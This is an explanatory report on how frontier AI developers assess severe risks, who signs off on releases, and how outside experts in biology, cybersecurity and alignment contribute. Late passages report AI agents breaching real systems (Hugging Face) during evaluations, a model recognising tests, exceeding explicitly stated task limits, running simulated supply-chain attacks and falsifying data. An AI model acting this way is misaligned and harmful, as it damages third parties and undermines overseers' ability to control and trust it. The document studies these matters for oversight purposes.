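# Experts in Frontier AI Risk Assessment: Who Is Consulted and How Much Their Advice Counts

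## How frontier developers assess risk and where experts come in

Frontier AI risk assessment means working out what severe harm a highly capable AI model could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the model's safeguards are good enough. Most of this work is done by frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of the questions are more about virology or network security than machine learning, so developers also consult outside experts. How much they do so, and with what effect, varies a good deal.

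### Severe risks and safety frameworks

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), severe risks include any foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four groups: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The list varies by company, but the most common concerns among the twelve companies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere, by contrast, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

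The policies that METR compared are safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. Most contain capability thresholds, which means that if tests show a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company has to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first, and took effect on 19 September 2023 according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged other developers to publish their policies before the AI summit it hosted that November. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

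In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in the assessment, wording that allows a company to answer that none do. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of them included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

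The commitments are voluntary, though legislators now use the frameworks as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

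GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful worked example of a risk assessment. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company published an unusual amount about how it reached that decision. The steps below are in logical order, but in practice they overlap, and developers repeat some of them during training.

### Threat modelling

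A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a specific harm. It comes first because it determines what later tests measure. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point to nuclear power and aviation as examples. Engineers in those fields combine event trees, which trace a failure forward to its consequences, with fault trees, which trace it back to its causes, so they can estimate a probability for each path. Campos and colleagues would like AI developers to do the same, and note that existing AI safety policies lack even semi-quantitative risk estimates.

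For biology, OpenAI wrote three scenarios at its "High" level, where the worry is a novice making a known pathogen. Each involves a different pathogen and kind of attacker. OpenAI is drafting four more for the "Critical" level, where the worry is an expert making something new. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report released with the model, the company showed the first set to a few trusted third parties. For the second set, it collected comments from expert reviewers and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists. The workshop helped OpenAI decide which bottlenecks to watch, such as coming up with creative ideas and doing hands-on laboratory work, and which evaluations to use for them. It also added to the safeguards OpenAI was considering.

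This is probably the step where outside specialists have the most to offer. Someone who has run an experiment knows which stages tend to fail, which a published protocol leaves out. The developer knows roughly what its next model will be able to do, which tools it will connect to the model and which customers will get access. It also holds the scenarios, which OpenAI keeps private because the details could help an attacker. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means that only the invited reviewers can judge whether OpenAI picked the right ones.

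Any list of risks drawn up in advance will miss some. Campos and colleagues therefore want third parties, as well as staff, to do open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of dangers. They give the example of models becoming able to take in more text at once. A threat model based on what a model learned in training would miss the help it can give after a user gives it many technical papers.

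### Capability evaluation

The developer next tests whether the model can do what the threat model describes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied one of the tests for Astra, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the questions. SecureBio had also given the test to 36 virology experts, who scored 22.1% on average. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's warning line of 31%, which was roughly the 80th percentile of the expert group.

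Outside experts wrote the questions for this test and also provided the baseline for judging Astra's score. OpenAI then made a correction that they could not easily have made themselves. Safety training leads Astra to refuse some questions it might well be able to answer, which lowers its score. OpenAI used probes to identify the refusals and counted them all as successes, which gives an upper bound of 63.11%. On another test, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the same correction raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, past the 80% warning line. An outside tester who saw only the raw answers could have concluded that Astra was below that line.

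The cyber tests show a similar gap. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Hardened targets matter because a model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. In a different test, OpenAI's own security experts gave Astra web access, source code and up to 64 subagents, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser. They then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took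 another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

Irregular ran its tests in sandboxes with no public internet access, and such differences may partly explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, Irregular's results alone would not have put Astra at the Critical level. As OpenAI acknowledges, a model may be able to do more than its test results show. The developer is usually best placed to find out how much more, because it has the computing power and knows the model's quirks.

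Two other outside testers appear regularly at this step. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that evaluates models for cyber, chemical-biological and other capabilities relevant to national security. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety and security* (2025) reports that CAISI had worked with OpenAI for more than a year by September 2025. Apollo Research is a private organisation that studies whether models deceive their overseers. It measured how often Astra showed signs of knowing that it was being tested, and the news site Forkast put the figure at 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This matters for all the other results because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

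### Safeguard testing

A dangerous capability matters less if users cannot access it, so developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers that watch for misuse, and restrict who gets the most powerful features. Red teamers then try to get past these safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

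Testing safeguards against a fixed set of known attacks reveals little about how they will handle new ones, so fresh attackers are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and their protections, has been red teaming OpenAI's safeguards since May 2025, but the product keeps changing, which makes the work difficult. With GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI altered its safeguards in response to a problem and said that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That conclusion is slightly too strong, given the external campaigns, but OpenAI ran those campaigns and reported their results itself.

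Time is also a constraint. When UK AISI examined how well overseers could follow Astra's reasoning, it noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis, and it did not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. Outsiders also have to ask the developer when the model will be released and which version will ship.

### Residual risk and the decision to release

Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as setting the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and comparing the results with them afterwards. In aviation, the US regulator set the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Campos and colleagues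 found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance of this sort. OpenAI's later framework sets a severity, the 50 deaths or $1 billion, but no maximum probability. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and it treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out.

Experts can make such a judgement less vague. Campos and colleagues suggest Delphi surveys, in which specialists give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise. For example, a panel might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The developer would still have to weigh the answer against information the panel cannot see, such as usage data and unpublished details of the safeguards. Anthropic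 also asks whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk, a question on which virologists have no special authority and AI companies arguably have none either.

OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards, and the company published only a summary. The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of company leaders, used the report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released the model but at first limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, the company "usually" seeks comments from trusted outsiders, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At both companies, insiders compile the file that decision-makers receive, and outside advice is one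 part of it.

### Monitoring and incident review

Developers monitor a model after release for misuse and for behaviour that the tests missed. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that they also need to monitor it before release. While working through a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

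OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training and inference run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of its stronger models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

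Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first, and OpenAI lists users, regulators and the press among its sources of warning. An outside investigator could also compare failures across companies, and would have less reason to soften the findings. But the developer owns the logs, so an investigator depends on what the developer shares.

OpenAI also said that it would revise its Preparedness Framework and intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. It did not name them or say what influence they would have. It is also unclear at every earlier step who is consulted, who decides whether to consult them, and what their advice changes.

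## Which company functions take part and who makes the decision

### Departments and sciences

Meta describes its risk assessment as multi-disciplinary. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) gives engineering, product management, compliance and privacy, security, legal, and policy as examples of the disciplines involved. These are company departments. The examples don't include biology, chemistry or social science, even though chemical and biological weapons are one of the framework's three risk areas. Version 1.1 (Meta, 2025) gave the same examples except for security, even though cyberattacks were one of its two risk areas.

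Scientists may still take part in a Meta assessment. The list only gives examples of who "could" take part, and an engineer may have a doctorate in biology. Meta also invites external experts to its threat-modelling workshops where it thinks they are relevant, develops refusal tests for chemical and biological topics with outside help, and expects to work with government officials on risks that only they know enough about. Still, a company could involve all six departments without including anyone who has experience growing viruses.

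This matters when someone has to decide whether a test result is good enough. Meta's BioTIER test measures how often a model refuses requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. As an illustration of its release criteria, Meta says that the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could therefore meet this criterion even if up to 60% of its answers under attack were unsafe. An engineer can measure the rate, a product manager knows how many people will have access, and a lawyer knows what the company has to disclose. But judging whether the 60% is tolerable requires someone who has done the laboratory work, because it depends on what the answers contain, for instance whether they would get a novice past a step that usually fails.

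Scientists can't replace the departments, though. If a virologist finds a dangerous answer, engineering has to fix the filter, security has to restrict access, and product has to move the launch date. Departments also have their own interests. A product team usually has a deadline, and a legal team mostly looks for legal exposure rather than danger. Consulting several sciences makes a finding more likely to be right, and the company can act on it more easily when several departments take part.

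### Who signs at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

The three companies' frameworks divide the work roughly as follows.

| | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Director of Alignment and Risk, with evaluation staff | Safety and research staff | Internal subject-matter experts |
| Advises | Research or product teams; other reviewers as needed | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff; usually some trusted outsiders |
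| Can challenge | Internal governance function; staff through a reporting channel | Safety Advisory Group; the board's Safety and Security Committee | Staff; the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Signs | Chief AI Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can reverse | Nobody named; the board has general oversight | Board of directors | Nobody named; in one special case the board and the Trust must approve first |

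The main change between Meta's versions 1.1 and 2 is that Meta now specifies who makes the decision. Version 1.1 let "a leadership team" approve a release but did not say who was on it. In version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the model's risk level before safeguards. After the safeguards are in place, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the launch. A later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The two passages are consistent if the Director can hold a model back but can't release it alone, though Meta does not say this explicitly.

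Named officers are easier to hold to account than an anonymous team, but there are only two of them, and one supervises the other. The same two people oversee the strictest access controls on a model at the "critical" level, where development may continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The framework assigns no separate body to decide what is acceptable. Meta's chief executive does not appear in the sign-off rules, but can presumably overrule the Chief AI Officer.

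OpenAI has a formal Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence written up by others and makes a recommendation to leadership, which then decides, as in the Astra decision. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a decision by never finishing its review. Such a delay could be dangerous if a deployed model needed an urgent fix. But the same rule also lets an executive launch a model before the group is ready. Leadership also appoints the group's members.

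On paper, the board is the stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI gave the committee its independent oversight role in September 2024, it said the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. But the power to reverse a decision is of little use if the committee doesn't know that staff disagree because the report it receives describes a consensus.

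These arrangements may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such a rule would create a decision point well before release, when the company has spent less money and made no promises to customers.

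Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to sign. It does not say what happens if they disagree. The officer's listed duties include approving deployment decisions, so presumably either of them can stop a release by not signing.

After they approve a risk report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with other staff's feedback on the draft. The Trust is a separate body whose members hold no shares in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report and to approve or reject the proposed reviewers. It has no general right to veto a release. Its main power is over the board, which it controls, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn expects Anthropic's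 planned stock-market listing to put growing pressure on this structure.

The Trust also has some of the scientific variety that the departmental lists lack. Its newest members are Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Stubbs, an astrophysicist. They probably know a good deal about financial crises and experimental evidence, but they normally see a risk report after the company has approved it.

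The board and the Trust must both approve the report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, meaning that Anthropic argues its model adds relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This argument is convenient for a company in a race, so it makes sense that the executives can't decide alone. But the trigger is fairly loose, because the current policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major. If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's permission. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, describes the approval rule as applying when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk, but the current policy uses "major role" for the duty to get approval and "partly" for a duty to publish more analysis under certain conditions.

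### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff test a model for early signs of dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan. The company named three internal councils that might review and approve the plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which council would decide in a given case, or whether one could overrule another.

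Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is closer to an ordinary corporate approval process. Staff document what the model can do before and after safeguards, and recommend how to deploy it. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide. They must consider whether the safeguards work and whether the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Microsoft's independent internal audit function and its board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

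G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board in the framework it published that same month. The members are its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. The board reviews safety protocols, risk assessments and escalation decisions, so a lawyer and a risk manager take part in the decision itself. Meta and Anthropic do not require a lawyer or a risk manager to sign off. None of the four job titles on G42's board suggests scientific expertise in weapons or disease.

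Of the six companies, only OpenAI clearly states in its safety framework that the board can reverse a decision, though in principle the directors of any of them could overrule an executive.

### Owning a risk, challenging it and auditing it

Meta says it manages risk through "Lines of Defense", a model that banks and other large companies have used for years. The usual version has three lines. The first is the team that creates the risk and has to control it, such as the engineers and product managers building an AI agent. The second is a risk or compliance team that sets standards and questions the first team's work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

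If a coding agent might help attackers, the product team is responsible for that risk, so it has to build the filters and show that they work. A separate risk team might object that the tests covered only one language, or that the testers gave up too soon, and ask for more testing. Months later, an internal auditor might check the records of ten launches and find that in three of them the product team never answered the risk team's questions. The auditor can then tell the board that the process is failing, even without knowing whether those three models were dangerous.

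People can only challenge a decision properly if the person they are challenging does not control their job. By this standard, Meta's structure is weaker than the term "lines of defence" suggests. The Director of Alignment and Risk should be able to object to a launch, but also carries out the risk assessment, manages the safeguards and is responsible for the reports that justify the launch. The Director reports to the Chief AI Officer, who runs the whole evaluation process and approves the deployment. Meta keeps some tests away from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them. An internal governance function also periodically reviews Meta's risk management. Under the framework, this function has access and resources, but no stated power to stop a launch and no stated reporting line to the board.

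Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also has a mixed role. The officer implements the policy, interprets it when the wording is unclear, approves deployments and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic has addressed part of this problem by letting staff report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports of violations. At Meta, every report ultimately reaches the Chief AI Officer, the Director and the internal governance function, and the text makes no exception for reports about the Chief AI Officer or the Director. Meta promises to protect employees who report in good faith and is still developing the protocol.

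Internal audit could make up for some of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as independent assurance about a company's governance, risk management and controls. It dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Auditors can be employees, outside contractors or both. Employees are easier to trust with secrets such as model weights, but a positive report is more credible when it comes from outsiders.

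Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things that an auditor could examine at an AI company. The first is the model, where the auditor checks whether the dangerous-capability tests measure what they should and whether the safeguards hold. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, slows releases and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response. The third is governance, including who may approve a release, who may override an objection and whether anyone recorded it. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid for longer, because reporting lines change less often than models do.

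Developers already pay for outside tests of particular capabilities and for security certifications. In December 2025, however, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance extended to company-wide governance or to whether developers followed their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy does provide for a third-party review of its procedures about once a year. The reviewers will check whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but they won't judge the outcomes. They might notice a missing signature, but they would not object to a bad decision with both required signatures.

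Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would then cover three releases, at least two of them already superseded. Continuous auditing would take up more of the safety team's time and require constant access to sensitive systems. A reasonable compromise would be to check governance once a year and review individual releases when something unusual happens, such as an executive overriding the risk team.

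All of this depends on employees being willing to object. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council. They say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns in ways that had been normal until the week before. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so all three had prepared the kind of evidence the advisory group reviews. They deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms.

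They have an obvious stake in the dispute, and their account doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified. Their worry about the effect on others is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons, because an employee who doesn't know why the three were dismissed can't be sure which objections are safe to make. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

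### A disputed launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a week. The security team has found a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on popular software, and wants to delay the release. The product team thinks it can fix the problem after launch. The legal team sees no breach of the law and does not object.

Of the three teams, only security specializes in judging whether the jailbreak is dangerous. The legal team answered a legal question, and its silence on the danger is weak evidence either way. The product team may know how many users could find the jailbreak, but it also wants to ship. The disagreement should therefore not be counted as two departments against one.

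At Meta, a rule might delay deployment before anyone has to exercise judgement. Meta first gives a model simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and does not deploy it until harder and more realistic tests are complete, even if the product team wants to launch sooner.

If the tests are finished and the dispute is about whether the safeguards are good enough, the security team's position is weaker. The relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, and a multidisciplinary group joins them "as needed". The product team is therefore likely to take part in the review, but the security team may take part only if someone decides it is needed. The Director could ask for two more weeks of testing, but the product team could take its case to the Chief AI Officer, the Director's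 boss. If that officer approves the launch, the framework has no step that sends the security team's objection to the board. Security staff who believed that the launch broke the framework or created a substantial danger to the public could use the confidential reporting channel, but the recipients of their report would include the officer who had overruled them.

As an intermediate option, Meta could also release the model to a small percentage of users first, after a preliminary assessment. If that assessment showed materially higher risk than before, Meta would have to add sufficient safeguards before even the limited release. This would suit the product team, but it would be a poor compromise if a single skilled attacker among the early users could do serious damage.

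Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a launch does not necessarily come with one. If this launch does, security can put its objection into the internal feedback, which Anthropic requires to go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report. They can still approve the release, but the feedback then goes to the board and the Trust, and the people who overruled the objection can't legitimately keep it from them. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and could notice if it understated the problem.

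If the launch falls between two reports, the policy requires less documentation. Anthropic must publish an analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and the officer must still approve relevant deployments. However, the security team's comments do not have to reach the board. The team could file a noncompliance report, which the company must investigate promptly, but a disagreement about how well a safeguard works is not necessarily a breach of the policy.

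The executives' reasons could also affect the outcome, because some require the approval of the board and the Trust. The executives need that approval if a major part of their case is that the jailbreak adds little because rival models already offer the same help, but not if they argue that the fix will be ready in time. The Trust could request an external review in either case, but Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment and does not make the launch wait for them.

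The security team has no veto at either company. At Anthropic its objection is more likely to reach people who don't work for the executives, but the policy only requires the company to pass the objection on "promptly" after approval. If the launch is a week away, the directors might not read it until the model is public. Waiting for them to read it would delay the release by a few days.

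## Which outside specialists are called in, and for what

Outside specialists have usually finished their work by the time executives consider a launch, and they may be few. One of the exercises that counted most in Anthropic's assessment of its June 2026 model involved six biologists.

### The jobs specialists do

Most of the work falls into five categories:

- Building threat scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists the methods that members of this industry body use, including workshops, surveys, commissioned studies and tabletop exercises that simulate how an attack might unfold.
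- Probing a model by hand to see how much real help it gives.
- Taking the same test as the model, which gives its score a human baseline.
- Running or grading uplift studies, which are trials of whether people do better with the model than without it.
- Reviewing the developer's own methods and evidence.

Specialists sometimes help with safeguards too. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a very broad filter on biology questions. It later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

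OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides third-party assessments into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to a question, as outside teams did for GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's work instead of repeating it. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about it. OpenAI lists red teaming, testing by government institutes and its advisory groups separately. It offers to pay all its third-party assessors and reviews what they want to publish.

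OpenAI had outside assessors review its methodology for testing the risks of gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and retrain. An attacker might retrain one to help with biological weapons or hacking, so OpenAI tried to do this itself and measured how dangerous the result was. Because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with the assessors, and it changed the retraining process after hearing their recommendations. Such reviewers can find gaps in the method, but they depend on the developer to run the experiment.

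Biology experts probed GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent. They tried their own scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, then scored how much it would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. They were probably better at judging the help to experts, since someone who has worked in a laboratory for years may fill in a missing step without noticing that a novice would get stuck there. An uplift study with novices would measure the help to them directly, but it takes longer and needs more people.

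OpenAI dates its outside testing from GPT-4, which more than 50 outside experts tested before its release in March 2023. For GPT-4o the following year, it used more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). They worked with successive versions of the model over several months. A large and varied group is good at finding many kinds of problems. Anthropic has used much smaller groups for the narrower question of whether a model could help make a new pathogen.

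### Biology and chemistry

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic assessed it against two thresholds. The first is whether a model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic already treated Mythos 5 as having crossed it. The second is whether a model can replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Much of the outside specialists' work was relevant to this second threshold.

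In one uplift study, ten PhD chemists worked independently on a task about a novel chemical agent. Seven had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group and says the overall uplift clustered at "moderate", but doesn't give scores for either group. With only three chemists in the control group, one unusually good or bad one could change the comparison considerably.

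In one biology trial, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps. Still, all five settled on the same main class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps when reviewers tested it. Anthropic mentions no control group, so the teams' reports are mostly their own impressions.

A virology trial of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gave clearer results. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports that participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Mean scores, as a fraction of full marks, ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The newer model helped participants more, but their plans still had several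 critical failures on average, and even one would presumably keep a plan from working.

The evidence that worried Anthropic most about Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise. An outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

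Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could make up for missing specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. It repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 for its September *System Card* (2026), and the result partly reversed. Two specialist teams slightly outscored three generalist teams, though the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With five or six teams, the ranking may depend as much on which biologists took part as on the model. Every team had the model, so the 40 to 95 days is the graders' estimate and not a measured comparison. Specialists still noticed some things the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

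Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to get a human baseline to compare with Mythos 5. Dyno's test provides a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. Test-takers predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for biologists who use machine learning. They had two to three hours, while Mythos 5 had a two-hour budget for using its tools and made eight attempts. Dyno graded the people and the model on the same rubric.

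Anthropic set two benchmarks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. On average, Mythos 5 passed the first for both prediction and design. It also beat the 90th percentile on prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design.

This is a strong baseline by the standards of the field. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls the people "candidates", which suggests they were applying for jobs and had good reason to try hard. But the test only covers one early step. Anthropic calls the skill necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences, and a good design on a computer is weak evidence that someone could make it in a laboratory.

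An expert baseline also no longer helps much in telling models apart once they all score far above it. Anthropic uses the same SecureBio virology test as OpenAI, with the same expert average of 22.1%. Every recent model scores more than twice that, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. After Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

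### Cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and alignment

In cybersecurity, the outside specialists are often companies. Irregular supplied the challenges used to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the three sets of tests. One set has 226 challenges, with the target systems grouped by how hard Irregular expects them to be. OpenAI has also hired another security firm, SpecterOps, to simulate attacks on OpenAI's corporate and cloud systems. These simulations test the company's defenses, which affect whether someone could steal a model, rather than the model's abilities.

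Security specialists can test a model's work more directly than biologists can. If a model writes an attack, they can run it on a copy of the target and see whether it works, whereas nobody can responsibly build a pathogen to find out whether a model's design was right. Security specialists still have to judge whether the copy resembles what a real attacker would face.

Most nuclear weapons specialists work for governments, and much of what they know is classified. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. There is much less public evidence about the role of specialists here than in biology. Anthropic's September 2026 card has no section on nuclear weapons, so readers cannot see how many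 specialists took part or what they concluded about that model.

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and whether it hides this. METR tested how far Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could do AI research on their own, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the models were not close to replacing the company's researchers. UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes went beyond its task even after testers had stated the limits explicitly. In a minority of cases, it carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

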